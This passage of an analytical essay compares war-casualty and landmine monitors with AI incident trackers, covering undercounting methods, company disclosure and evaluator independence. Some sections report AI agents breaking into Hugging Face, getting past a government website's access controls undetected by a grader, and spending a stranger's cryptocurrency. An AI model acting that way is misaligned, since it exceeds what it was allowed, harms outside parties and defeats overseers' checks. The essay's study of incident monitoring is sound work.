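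Airwars relies on published allegations, so its range could be too low. For *The Uncounted* in *The New York Times Magazine*, the journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal (2017) avoided this problem by checking the official record against strike sites on the ground. Between April 2016 and June 2017 they visited the sites of nearly 150 strikes in northern Iraq, including all 103 airstrikes they could identify in two town centres and one district of East Mosul. They interviewed survivors and neighbours, examined bomb fragments and satellite images, and gave the coalition the coordinates.

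One strike in five had killed a civilian, 31 times the rate of one in 157 that the coalition's data implied for Iraq as a whole.

Khan and Gopal's choice of areas can't account for a gap this large. They studied built-up places that had been heavily bombed, where a strike is more likely to kill a bystander than one on a desert road. But even if their rate applied to only a tenth of the coalition's strikes in Iraq and the other nine-tenths killed no bystanders, the overall rate would be one in 50, still three times the official one.

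### The dispute over Iraq's dead

The longest argument about undercounting concerns the Iraq war that began in 2003. Iraq Body Count, a project run from Britain, lists violent civilian deaths from press reports and adds figures from morgues, hospitals and officials. Other researchers asked a sample of households who had died, then scaled the answers up to the whole population.

| Source | Method | Violent deaths, March 2003 to mid-2006 |
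| --- | --- | --- |
| Iraq Body Count | Press and official records | About 48,000 civilians |
| Iraq Family Health Survey | 9,345 households in nearly 1,000 places | 151,000 (range 104,000–223,000) |
| Burnham and colleagues, *The Lancet* | 1,849 households in 47 places | 601,000 (range 426,000–794,000) |

Iraq Body Count leaves out fighters and the surveys include them, which explains part of the gap between the top row and the others. This difference doesn't explain why estimates from two surveys of the same population, over nearly the same months, differ by a factor of four.

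Critics concentrated on the 2006 *Lancet* survey. Its interviewers found about 300 violent deaths after the invasion, and each represented roughly 2,000 in the final estimate, so a small error in choosing households could have a large effect. Johnson, Spagat and colleagues (2008) argued that the published procedure favoured houses near main streets, where car bombs and patrols were most common, and that this could have inflated the result about threefold. Gilbert Burnham's team replied that its interviewers had covered other streets as well. In 2009 the American Association for Public Opinion Research found that Burnham had broken its code of ethics by refusing to disclose basic details of the method. When interviewers asked for death certificates, families produced them for about nine in ten deaths, which implies that Iraqi offices had issued around half a million for violent deaths. No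 central tally came near that number, though central record-keeping had largely broken down.

The Iraq Family Health Survey, which the government ran with the World Health Organization, has weaknesses that tend to make its count too low. Some families may have hesitated to tell a government employee about a killing. Interviewers could not reach about a tenth of the chosen areas because they were too dangerous, so the statisticians filled the gap using Iraq Body Count's data on how violence varied between regions. They also raised the result, assuming that families had not mentioned 35 per cent of deaths. The estimate therefore rests partly on an assumption and isn't fully independent of Iraq Body Count's tally of press reports.

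The government survey still deserves more weight. Violence in Iraq was concentrated in particular neighbourhoods, so the number of places a survey visits matters more than the number of households, and the government survey visited about twenty times as many places. If its estimate is right, Iraq Body Count had recorded roughly a third of violent deaths by mid-2006. A later household survey by Hagopian and colleagues (2013) did not resolve the argument. It estimated that the war had caused 405,000 deaths by 2011, including deaths from causes other than violence, with a range from 48,000 to 751,000.

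In October 2010 WikiLeaks published nearly 392,000 American military field reports from 2004 to 2009, which gave researchers another list to compare. The reports recorded about 109,000 deaths and classed 66,081 of them as civilian. Iraq Body Count checked a sample against its own records and estimated that it already had more than three-quarters of those civilian deaths and that about 15,000 were new to it. Carpenter, Fuller and Roberts (2013), in *WikiLeaks and Iraq Body Count*, drew a random sample of about 2,400 incidents from the reports and found likely matches in Iraq Body Count for only 46 per cent of the deaths.

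Much of that disagreement is about what counts as a match. Iraq Body Count includes monthly morgue totals, so a man shot on a Baghdad street may be counted in one of them without an entry giving the date and place. But Carpenter's team looked for individual events.

The press missed small incidents far more often than large ones. Iraq Body Count recorded 94 per cent of the incidents that killed at least 20 people, but only 17 per cent of those that killed one person. It was also more likely to record events in less violent areas. Someone who relied on the press would have seen mostly large attacks, such as car bombs, and missed much of the daily killing of individuals, which a policy to protect civilians would also have needed to address.

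### Estimating the missing cases from two lists

When two lists cover the same harm, the overlap between them gives an estimate of how many cases both missed. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count fish.

Suppose hospitals list 200 cases, the police list 150, and 50 cases appear on both lists. The police have 50 of the hospitals' 200 cases, or a quarter. If they are equally good at finding the cases that hospitals don't have, their 150 cases are a quarter of the total, so the total is about 600:

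total = (200 × 150) ÷ 50 = 600

The two lists contain 300 different cases between them, so another 300 are on neither.

The method has worked well in Gaza. Jamaluddine and colleagues (2025) compared three lists of the dead for the war's first nine months: hospital records, an online form that relatives filled in for the health ministry, and obituaries on social media. They estimated 64,260 deaths from injury, about 41 per cent of which were missing from the ministry's count of 37,877. Michael Spagat, a critic of the 2006 *Lancet* survey, then led a survey of 2,000 households, which put violent deaths by early January 2025 at about 75,000. The ministry's count was about 39 per cent lower, so two quite different methods found nearly the same gap. Women, children and older people made up much the same share of the dead in the household survey as in the ministry's records, so in this war the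 unrecorded dead resembled the recorded dead in age and sex.

Gazans have identity numbers, which make it easier to tell whether two lists contain the same person. Matching is harder elsewhere, and the estimated death toll depends on how it is done. Iraq Body Count recorded around 90,000 civilian deaths for the years the American logs cover. Carpenter's matching suggests this was 46 per cent of the true total, which would be about 195,000. Iraq Body Count's own matching implies a total nearer 117,000.

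The other main assumption is that appearing on one list doesn't change a case's chance of appearing on the other. This assumption fails in Myanmar. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines notes that media tied to the military report mines laid by its opponents, media tied to the opposition report mines laid by the military, and very few incidents appear in both. An estimate based on such a small overlap would be far too high.

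When lists depend on each other, the choice of model can change the estimate a great deal, as it did in Peru. The country's truth commission had reports of about 24,000 people killed or disappeared in the war with the Shining Path guerrillas, and in 2003 it used overlapping lists to estimate a total of 69,000. Silvio Rendón reanalysed the data in 2019 and estimated 48,000. He also concluded that the state had killed more people than the guerrillas, the reverse of the commission's finding.

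AI trackers have the opposite problem from Myanmar's media. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* concludes that the AIID and AIM probably draw on largely the same sources. Suppose newspapers cover 250 of 600 incidents, and two trackers search those newspapers separately. One finds 80 per cent of the covered incidents and the other finds 60 per cent, but neither finds any of the 350 that newspapers missed.

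| | Hospitals and police | Two trackers reading the press |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Actual cases | 600 | 600 |
| Cases that either list could find | 600 | 250 |
| First list | 200 | 200 |
| Second list | 150 | 150 |
| On both lists | 50 | 120 |
| Estimated total | 600 | 250 |

Because the trackers overlap so much, they look nearly complete, and an analyst would conclude that they had missed 20 cases when they had missed 370. The formula correctly estimates the number of incidents in the newspapers, but the other 350 were not in the newspapers and so could not appear on either list.

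When editors or software fail to merge records of the same event, the error runs in the other direction. If the event appears in both trackers under different dates and the analyst treats it as two, the overlap shrinks and the estimate rises. Allmendinger and colleagues kept doubtful pairs separate when they pooled the trackers, which is a sensible rule for a database but a poor one for this calculation. An estimate from the AIID and AIM could therefore be too high or too low, and an analyst could not tell which from the two databases alone.

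A list that doesn't depend on the press, such as California's compulsory collision reports for driverless cars, would be much better for comparison. Courts, insurers, fraud helplines and coroners could supply other such lists.

### Which AI harms the trackers miss

Mengesha and colleagues describe a series of six filters that a case must pass to enter a public tracker. Somebody has to detect the harm and recognise that AI was involved. A record has to survive and reach a person willing to report it. The tracker has to pick up that report, and the event has to fit its definition. Losses compound across the filters, so if a case had a 70 per cent chance of passing each one, only 12 per cent of cases would get through.

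When a chatbot gives an American user a shocking reply and the user posts it online, the incident easily gets recorded. Mengesha and colleagues contrast this with a credit-scoring model that gives lower scores to residents of certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English. Nobody there has the money to sue, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having identified the pattern.

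There is direct evidence that private harms are heavily undercounted. Umbach and colleagues (2024) asked more than 16,000 people in ten countries whether anyone had used AI to make sexual images of them without their consent, and 2.2 per cent said yes. That is around 350 victims in one survey, when the entire AIID held fewer than 1,500 incidents of every kind. Conversations about suicide are even more private. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that millions of them are harmful, and the trackers have recorded almost none of these.

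Diffuse harms are hard to record even when people notice them. Atherton and McGregor include only specific events in the AIID, and the Dutch benefits scandal became one only after years of outside investigation. War monitors have the same difficulty with "reverberating effects", such as illness after a strike on a water plant. Explosive Weapons Monitor says these are obvious in retrospect but hard to tie to a particular attack, partly because nobody measured conditions beforehand. The harm from a hiring tool that slightly lowers thousands of people's chances of being hired is similarly hard to trace.

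Language also strongly affects which cases are recorded, as Atherton's finds in south-eastern Europe showed. The AIID had received 5,866 submissions by the spring of 2026, and 4,932 of them came from just 123 named contributors. According to Mengesha and colleagues, most contributors submit articles they happen to read, although some run searches and use translation tools. The countries that appear to have AI incidents therefore depend heavily on what these people usually read.

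Some victims don't know that AI harmed them. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) played real and cloned voices to listeners, who took a clone to be the same person as the original about 80 per cent of the time. They correctly identified a cloned voice as artificial only about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A pensioner who has just sent money to a cloned "grandson" is in a worse position, because the listeners knew that some voices were fake.

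Keith Anderson, an economist at the US Federal Trade Commission, found in 2021 that only about 5 per cent of victims of mass-market fraud had complained to a government body or to the Better Business Bureau, a consumer organisation. At that rate, the 4,400 complaints of AI-related investment fraud that the FBI received in 2025 would represent about 90,000 cases. The true multiplier is probably lower than 20, because people who lose a lot of money complain more often. Whatever the multiplier, the estimate omits victims who complained without knowing that AI was involved.

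### Fuller counts or surveys

Casualty recorders want monitors to keep adding cases, and many who document AI harm agree. A survey can estimate that 2 per cent of people have been victims, but it can't identify the app that produced the images, put a lawyer in touch with a victim or show an engineer how a safeguard failed. Surveys can also be badly wrong, as at least one of the Iraqi estimates must be, and they are useless for rare events. A survey of 20,000 people would find about 400 victims of a harm that affects one person in 50, but probably none of a harm that affects one in 100,000. No survey would have found the dozen or so Americans wrongly arrested after facial recognition errors.

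Mengesha and colleagues think incident records are valuable but limited. They recommend surveys and data from the companies that run the systems when a harm is common enough to show up in a population survey, as sexual deepfakes are, or too private for anyone to report. Companies can measure what no outsider sees, but they choose what to release, as OpenAI did with its figures on conversations about suicide.

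The record of the older monitors supports using surveys for common harms, because counts miss cases and the share they miss varies. Mengesha and colleagues' year-on-year comparisons are valid only if the recorded share of cases is steady. But that share has varied up to sixfold between vaccines for the same reaction, and more than tenfold between two battles of the same campaign. Nobody has shown that it is steadier for AI. Fuller counts don't solve this by themselves, because a burst of effort, like the search in the Balkans, changes the share again.

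The case for fuller counts is much stronger for rare and severe harms, because each record carries more information and a small team could find a large share of the cases.

A study could test how many cases incident lists miss. Researchers would choose one common harm, such as sexual deepfakes, in a country of about ten million adults, and survey 20,000 of them in each of two consecutive years. If 1 per cent had been victims in the past year, each survey would find about 200 victims, enough to detect a change of roughly a fifth. Over the same two years, editors who work in the country's languages would compile the fullest list of cases they could with help from police and helplines, while the AIID and AIM continued as usual.

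Checking whether the surveyed victims were on the editors' list would be nearly pointless, because if there were 100,000 victims a year and the editors found 500, only one of the 200 victims in the survey would be likely to appear. Researchers should instead check whether the number of cases on the list rises and falls with the survey's estimates, and whether the people on it resemble the surveyed victims in age, region and severity of harm. If so, the money should go to building such lists, which also help individual victims. If the list mainly follows press attention or the editors' effort, researchers should use surveys to estimate the number of victims and a smaller set of well-documented cases to explain how the harm occurs.

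Deaths need a different design, closer to Khan and Gopal's. Researchers could take a random sample of 1,000 suicides from one American state's coroners and, with the families' consent, read any chatbot conversations left on the dead people's devices. They would then check whether each case appeared in the trackers. If a chatbot had encouraged even five of the 1,000, that would imply about 250 such deaths a year across the country. The handful in the trackers would be a very small fraction of those.

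## What cooperation with governments and companies yields

Researchers would need access to coroners' files to look for chatbot conversations in a sample of suicides. Harm monitors often depend on records held by others, frequently by the party they are monitoring. A monitor can ask for access and accept the conditions, or work only from outside sources. Landmine Monitor has drawn on governments' own reports since 1999. Airwars answered a military coalition's questions for several years, and in 2026 outside evaluators started working inside an AI company.

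### The yearly reports on landmines

Article 7 of the Mine Ban Treaty requires each member government to report to the UN Secretary-General within 180 days of joining, and then by 30 April every year. The report covers the mines a government has stockpiled, the mines it has destroyed, the areas still mined, the mines it keeps for training and the laws it has passed to enforce the treaty. The UN publishes the reports online.

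In 2025, 79 of the 163 governments that owed a report sent one, or 48 per cent, according to the Twenty-Second Meeting of the States Parties' *Status of implementation of the Convention by States Parties* (2025). The ICBL had counted 80 reports the year before and called the rate "alarmingly low". Most of the 84 governments that sent nothing in 2025 had also missed earlier years. Antigua and Barbuda last reported in 2000, and Tuvalu has still not sent its first report, which was due in August 2012.

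The overall reporting rate makes the gap look worse than it is. Forty-nine members have no duty left under the treaty except the report itself, and governments without mines have little to report. Of the 34 governments that the same document lists as still having mined land to clear, 26 reported. Two of the other eight, Cyprus and Palestine, do not control their remaining minefields. The other six were Burkina Faso, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Eritrea, Ethiopia, Niger and Nigeria, which are poor or at war and among the places where outsiders most need the information.

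No one can fine a government for failing to report under the Mine Ban Treaty. The treaty's compliance committee, made up of member states, told the Twenty-Second Meeting of the States Parties (2025) that it had written to governments that had unfinished duties and had not reported. The committee describes its approach as cooperative dialogue. Its members that year were Belgium, Cambodia, Germany and Peru. While Cambodia sat on the committee, Thailand accused Cambodia of laying new mines on their border.

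When governments do report, Landmine Monitor checks their figures against earlier years. Sri Lanka declared 7,339 mines kept for training in its report for 2023. It then said it had used 2,304 of them in 2024. That should have left 5,035, but it declared 6,121. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines notes that Sri Lanka may have acquired more mines without reporting them. The researchers found a gap of just 21 mines in Tunisia's figures the same way. They also look for totals that don't change, because the treaty lets a government keep only the minimum it needs for training, and mines that go unused for years start to look like a stockpile. Bangladesh keeps 12,050 mines and last reported using any in 2013.

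This checking has limits. Ukraine has declared the same stockpile of 3,364,433 mines every year since 2020, including 605 in Crimea, which Russia seized in 2014. Ukraine says it cannot take an inventory until Russian forces leave, so the figure may be wrong even if Ukraine reported it in good faith. The Monitor also makes mistakes. Its 2025 edition lists Oman among four states that have never reported using up a retained mine, but a table on the next page shows that Oman used 30 in 2024.

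Monitors can find it hard to establish even who has reported. *SRAAP Results of 2025 monitoring relating to survey and clearance*, from Mine Action Review, a second independent monitor, lists Ukraine as not having filed its report for 2024 by 1 November 2025, although the Landmine Monitor edition that went to press that autumn quotes that report. The UN's online database developed a fault in September, which prevented the Landmine Monitor from updating its count of filers and may explain the discrepancy.

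Still, the reports contain data no outsider could collect. Member governments took 1,115 square kilometres off their lists of mined or suspect land in 2024. Nearly 80 per cent of it came off after surveyors gathered information and decided there was no reason to suspect mines there. The area that deminers cleared fell by 40 per cent from the year before. The Monitor could distinguish cleared land from land removed by survey only because governments had reported them separately.

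The Monitor uses governments' data without deferring to them. Ukraine argues that it can suspend some of its treaty duties during an international war, and UN News (2025) reports that the Monitor publicly disputes this on legal grounds. The Monitor can do this because governments owe their reports to the other members of the treaty, so a government that resents its criticism cannot stop reporting without also breaking a commitment to 165 other states.

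### The coalition's questions to Airwars

No treaty governed Airwars' dealings with the US-led coalition against Islamic State, so the coalition decided when to ask for help and what to do with the answers. When it asked for details such as a building's coordinates or the number of people killed in one neighbourhood, Airwars' staff searched their archive and replied, hoping the coalition would acknowledge more of the civilians it had killed.

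Airwars found out what had happened to its replies only after *The New York Times* sued for the coalition's internal assessments and published more than 1,300 of them. Airwars matched 70 of 91 requests it had received between December 2016 and October 2017 to the released files, and describes the results in *In many cases, our attempts to help US track civilian deaths*, published by Responsible Statecraft. The coalition had accepted causing harm in three of these cases and judged the other 67 "non-credible".

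Most of the assessments stopped at the first stage, a list of yes-or-no questions on which a single "no" ended the assessment. The coalition went past this stage in only seven cases. It closed at least 18 cases before Airwars replied, and Airwars found no sign that it reopened any of them.

One of the 18 concerned a strike near a roundabout in Tabaqa, Syria, in April 2017, which reportedly killed three civilians. That November the coalition asked Airwars for coordinates. Airwars sent a satellite image marking an area of 350 by 260 metres, but the coalition had already rejected the claim as not specific enough to justify a search for strikes. A year later the coalition announced that it had too little information about the time and place.

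Some cases also failed because Airwars' information was vague. When it could not tell from local reports which victims had died in which of several places, the coalition usually closed the file instead of searching them all. It did this 15 times. But precise information did not always help. When asked about strikes on three Mosul neighbourhoods that had killed up to 22 people, Airwars gave the exact time and coordinates of a strike in one of them, and the coalition dismissed the claim because it had not bombed one of the others.

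Airwars was assessing its own usefulness and chose the sample itself. The coalition may also have asked mainly about cases it already doubted, in which case three out of 70 is a poor guide to how it treated stronger allegations. That would not explain why it closed files without waiting for answers it had requested.

The exchange worked as intended at least once. After a series of strikes on Tabaqa in March 2017, Airwars gave exact coordinates for most of the sites. The coalition compared them with its own strike log, found three matching strikes and changed its finding to credible. It accepted one death and one injury, though local people had reported 10 to 20 deaths. The match depended on information from both sides, because Airwars knew where people had died and only the coalition knew where it had dropped bombs.

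Cooperating with the coalition took a good deal of Airwars' staff time but compromised its independence very little, because Airwars had compiled its public archive first and kept publishing estimates several times higher than the coalition's. The archive also allowed it to audit the coalition later. Airwars learned more about how the coalition handled allegations from one newspaper's lawsuit than from years of polite correspondence. It has also gone to a tribunal in Britain to challenge the Ministry of Defence's secrecy.

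### Five answers from companies

The AIID invites companies to respond to incidents that involve them, following the practice in cybersecurity, where firms routinely publish notices about their own flaws. Its editors began tagging responses in 2023 and had tagged 163 reports by March 2025, covering only 48 incidents. Richards and colleagues read all the reports and concluded that only five met the AIID's own definition of a response, a proactive public acknowledgement by the developer or deployer.

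Much of the rest recorded what people other than the developer had done. One incident, in which fake nude images of pupils circulated at a New Jersey high school, had 21 recorded responses from parents, the school, police and legislators, but none from the software's maker. Other reports quoted a company spokesperson answering a journalist, often blaming someone else. When a hospital algorithm for detecting sepsis turned out to make far more errors than advertised, its developer said that customers could adjust it.

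The genuine responses include Microsoft's blog post about Tay, a chatbot that began posting racist messages within a day of its release, and Google's statement about the historically absurd images produced by its Gemini model. A security robot's operator issued a report after the machine ran into a toddler in a shopping centre. The companies could hardly have denied these incidents. They promised to learn from what had happened but did not say what they had learned or what they would do differently, which other developers could have used.

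Knowing who was responsible did not make a response much more likely either. The same organisation had built and deployed the system in 45 per cent of all incidents but in only 33 per cent of those with a tagged response. Richards and colleagues tentatively suggest that companies make more effort when the harm is to an organisation than when it is to an individual. Microsoft, for example, opened an investigation within a month when another organisation was harmed.

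A database that depends on press coverage will miss some company responses. A company may have explained itself to its customers, or posted a notice that no volunteer submitted. But hundreds of frank explanations are unlikely to have gone unnoticed by everyone who follows the subject.

### Why companies avoid writing things down

After waiting eight years for companies to join in, McGregor published an explanation, which is that the firms that understand a failure best have the most reason not to describe it. To sue for damages, a claimant has to show harm, and a catalogue of AI incidents is by definition a list of harms. The claimant's lawyers most want a candid internal account of how a product hurt someone, and a court can order the company to hand it over.

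He thinks the danger is growing. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, and about 2,000 similar suits were waiting on the outcome. Courts are also increasingly willing to treat software as a product that can be defective. He advises companies to collect incidents privately and have their own lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without adding to the company's liabilities. In the long run he wants "blameless" reporting of the kind he credits for aviation's safety, where people learn from a first failure and nobody is punished for it.

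Drug companies also have the incentive he describes. They face enormous lawsuits over side effects, yet they send regulators well over a million reports a year, because the law requires it and because American rules state that a report is not an admission that the drug caused the harm. Fear of lawsuits seems to suppress voluntary records much more than compulsory ones. Some AI reporting rules and bills already contain similar protection for those who report.

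McGregor does not mention a drawback of his interim advice. If lawyers turn each incident into a private instruction to engineers, the company's own product may improve, but its competitors learn nothing, which is the problem he founded the AIID to solve.

One reason to name companies is that people who are harmed cannot claim compensation from an unnamed developer. Customers need names too. The American cities that cancelled their contracts for licence plate readers could do so because journalists had reported which company's cameras they were. Names also help others add evidence, as when a second family recognises what happened to the first. The AIID lists alleged developers and deployers by name, so a company that accepted its founder's invitation would be confiding in an organisation that also publishes accusations against it.

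The AIID's record gives both sides some support. Naming companies has produced hardly any explanations, which supports McGregor's argument. But no company has used a blameless channel for reporting AI incidents on any scale, so that alternative has been tested only in other industries.

### How aviation keeps its reporters' names secret

A 1974 crash led to American aviation's confidential reporting scheme. On 1 December a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

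The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decided to pay for a system for reporting mistakes, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA took over running it in 1976. A pilot, controller or mechanic who has made or seen a mistake sends NASA a form. An analyst may telephone for details, and NASA then returns the strip of the form that carries the sender's name and keeps no copy. It publishes many of the anonymous accounts in a public, searchable database. If the FAA learns of the error some other way, it will generally waive the penalty, as long as the mistake was inadvertent and the person reported it to NASA within ten days.

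The promise does not extend to crimes or accidents. When an aircraft crashes, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates, names the airline and the manufacturer, and publishes its view of the cause. The law bars the Board's conclusions from suits for damages, but families can still sue using other evidence. Aviation's blameless approach therefore applies mainly to errors that hurt nobody.

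A scheme for AI incidents could copy this division. An engineer who noticed an agent accessing systems it shouldn't could report it in confidence to a neutral body. Deaths, wrongful arrests and other harm to outsiders would go to a public investigator, who would name those involved. McGregor's call for a blameless culture is far more persuasive for the engineer's report than for a death.

Two features of aviation reporting would be hard to reproduce for AI. NASA receives around 100,000 reports a year from people at many airlines, so an account of a misread altitude could have come from almost any of them once the names are removed. Only a handful of companies build the leading AI models, so an account of an unusual failure in training might identify one of them even with the names carefully removed. Pilots also usually report their own mistakes on aircraft types that hundreds of crews fly,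 whereas an AI engineer would be reporting an employer's confidential work.

Incident details also can't be kept confidential from the victim. A near miss between aircraft usually has no victim to inform, but if an AI agent copies data from a hospital, the hospital needs to know which company's agent did it and what data it took.

### OpenAI's 19 cases

After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI created a public page for cases in which its models had done things nobody authorised. In September it published six cases and introduced an internal process for reporting safety problems (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). By 16 October the page held 19 cases (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*), nearly four times as many official accounts as Richards and colleagues had found from all companies together.

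The entries contain evidence that no newspaper could have obtained. One describes how a model got past the access controls on a government statistics website, what it wrote to itself about whether this was ethical, and how the automated grader marking its work did not consistently flag this. Another developer could use this to check whether its own graders reward the same behaviour.

The cases were also published late. Most of the 19 dated from May or June. The four that OpenAI added in mid-October all happened in June, and it did not learn of three of them until August or September. A legal deadline that starts when a company becomes aware of an incident would not have sped up those three, because the delay was in noticing them. The company says it has since extended its monitoring to all of its reinforcement learning and evaluation traffic. The newest case on the page, from 6 October, was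 published within ten days.

OpenAI did not name the government whose website the model had entered, and it did not immediately answer when *Fortune* asked. Without the name, readers cannot ask the site's owners what they lost or how long OpenAI took to tell them. Any record written only by the responsible party has this weakness, because that party picks the cases and can leave out the details needed to check them.

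The page counts against the strongest form of McGregor's argument, since OpenAI was already facing many lawsuits when it started writing it. But the cases Forlini describes involve agents intruding on websites or spending a stranger's cryptocurrency during tests. These are very different from the deaths over which families are suing, and OpenAI gives its account of those in court filings. Public embarrassment seems to have led the company to publish records of the first kind of failure but not the second, which is more expensive.

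### What evaluators may publish

An outside evaluator sees evidence before the company has decided what to make public. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, is the most prominent such evaluator. It mostly assesses the risk of future harm and does not record incidents, but an incident investigator would also have to negotiate with companies over what to publish.

METR assessed the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might deliberately cause harm. It wrote each company a private report, and the company could approve which non-public evidence appeared in the public version. The companies had no editorial control over the rest, according to METR's summary, which Backlist reposted as *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*.

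In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic gave a METR team access similar to its employees'. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so the company wants outsiders to read it and publish their reasoned conclusions. Anthropic also says evaluators should not hold equity in the companies they assess.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) begins with the terms of the review. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could tell readers that Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own threshold for early warning, a view that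 a reviewer controlled by the company would not be expected to publish.

Cooperation can limit what investigators publish, as a companion report shows. METR staff, equal to about two and a half full-time people, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying how fast its models were improving. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal figures on computing power, staffing and the use of AI. They estimated that the models were improving about twice as fast as before, though 1.3 or three times would not have surprised them. But Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other researchers therefore have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

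Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges adds that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to stand aside.

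Gyges wrote in September, before METR published its disagreement with Anthropic. That disagreement is some evidence against the charge of closeness, but it doesn't affect the point about authority. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks, but an AI company can remove its evaluators, which a bank cannot do with its supervisors.

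The right to disclose redactions is valuable because it lets readers know on the day of publication where the gaps are, as METR's readers do. Airwars, by contrast, learned that the coalition had ignored its evidence only when a newspaper went to court. Anyone who negotiates access to a company's incident records should insist on this right, and on the right to state when the company told the people affected.

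### Who pays

Money gives the monitored party another hold over a monitor, and the organisations compared here have made very different choices about it.

| | Who pays | What the monitored parties supply | Strings attached |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Landmine Monitor | Ten governments, counting the Holy See, and private donors | Annual treaty reports | American money excludes research on ban policy |
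| Airwars | Foundations and private donors | Occasional questions, admissions and denials | Refuses money from governments fighting in the wars it monitors |
| Uppsala Monitoring Centre | Sales of its own products, largely to drug companies | Reports, through national authorities | National authorities decide what to forward |
| AIM | The OECD, and so mainly its member governments | Nothing directly | Governments oversee the organisation |
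| AIID | Donors and grants | Almost nothing | None from the companies it lists |
| METR | Donors; free use of Anthropic's models during its work there | Internal data and interviews | The company can redact, and can end the access |

Landmine Monitor looks the most compromised of these, but it has not acted that way. Its 2025 edition shows that Canada and France, which both fund it, each keep more than a thousand mines for training, and that in 2024 Canada used up one and France seven. The campaign condemned the US decision in November 2024 to supply antipersonnel mines to Ukraine, and the United States was still listed as a funder of the Monitor a year later. Ten governments fund the Monitor, so no single one can easily silence it. Most of them also belong to the treaty and want others to comply with it, so they benefit from an honest count even when it embarrasses them slightly. No group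 of AI companies has an equally clear interest in a public list of its own failures.

Funders can still influence a monitor by choosing which work to pay for. If Landmine Monitor lost its American funding, its counting would suffer first, but its research on whether governments obey the ban would continue.

Drug regulation had a more serious version of this problem. Since 1992 manufacturers have paid the US Food and Drug Administration fees that now cover well over half the cost of its work on human drugs. For the first ten years the law allowed the agency to spend those fees on reviewing new drugs but not on watching for harm after approval. Vioxx went on sale during that period. Nobody can show that better-funded monitoring would have caught its harm sooner, but the fees were speeding up approvals without adding staff to look for side effects.

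Aid cuts can damage a monitor even when its own budget is untouched. The United States used to provide a third of all international funding for mine action. After it made cuts, programmes ended in Afghanistan, Iraq, Yemen, Colombia, Tajikistan and Zimbabwe (Le Poidevin, 2025, *Landmine casualties hit a four-year high*). When clearance teams leave, the Monitor loses a source and records fewer of the casualties that still occur, so a cut in aid could look like an improvement in the statistics.

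Independence has a different drawback for Airwars, which turns down money from the governments best able to fund it and has a long backlog of incidents from Gaza. An AI harm tracker that refused money from AI companies, and from governments that buy their products, would probably build up a similar backlog.

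## Whether monitoring has changed policy

A backlog of unfinished records matters less if the finished ones change what governments and companies do. Monitors often claim this influence, but it is hard to check because a government that changes a policy usually has several reasons and seldom lists them. Persuasive evidence would show that officials cited the monitor's data and made a specific change because of it, and would include a plausible account of what they would have done otherwise.

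An American vaccine recall almost fully meets that standard. Regulators licensed RotaShield, which protects babies against a virus that causes severe diarrhoea, in August 1998. By the following July, the national vaccine reporting system had received 15 reports of vaccinated babies with intussusception, a dangerous folding of the bowel. Federal officials cited those reports when they asked doctors to stop giving the vaccine. They then compared babies with and without the condition and found a link to the vaccine, later estimated at about one extra case per 10,000 babies. The manufacturer withdrew the vaccine that October. Unvaccinated babies get intussusception too, so without the reports a risk this small might have gone unnoticed for years.

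### What Landmine Monitor added to the ban

Landmine Monitor could not have caused the mine ban, since governments signed the treaty in December 1997 and the first edition appeared in May 1999. It also could not have contributed much to the early destruction of stockpiles. Human Rights Watch (2019) reports that governments had destroyed more than 12 million mines by the time the treaty took effect in March 1999, over a fifth of the 55 million they have destroyed in all.

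The treaty gave each member four years to destroy its stockpile, and no government facing the first deadline, in March 2003, missed it. Most armies blew their mines up in the open, which was cheap and quick. Publicity did not speed up the work where it was difficult. Ukraine inherited about six million Soviet "butterfly" mines filled with a toxic liquid explosive and missed its 2010 deadline. Greece missed its 2008 deadline. Contract disputes then delayed the work, and explosions later destroyed its contractor's plant in Bulgaria, killing 15 workers.

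The mines that governments keep for training are a better test of the Monitor's influence, because the treaty sets no number or deadline that would force governments to cut them. The Monitor published the totals and drew attention to the largest. Chile first planned to keep 28,647 mines and now keeps just over 2,000. Turkmenistan declared 69,200 in 2003. After the International Campaign to Ban Landmines and several governments objected, it agreed to destroy them and invited campaigners to watch. The campaigners discovered that officials had counted containers instead of the mines inside, and that the true number was 572,200. Human Rights Watch says dozens of governments reduced their holdings after this kind of attention. But in 2019, 37 governments still kept more than 1,000 mines each despite the publicity.

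Governments also cared about the Monitor's other lists. Egypt and Iraq came off its list of mine producers after they supplied new statements and information, according to Landmine Monitor (2005). This shows that officials read the list and wanted their countries removed, though a new statement is weaker evidence of a policy change than the closure of a factory. The Monitor did not always accept a government's word. Landmine Monitor (2005) still listed nine countries as affected by mines or unexploded shells although their governments had declared no mined areas.

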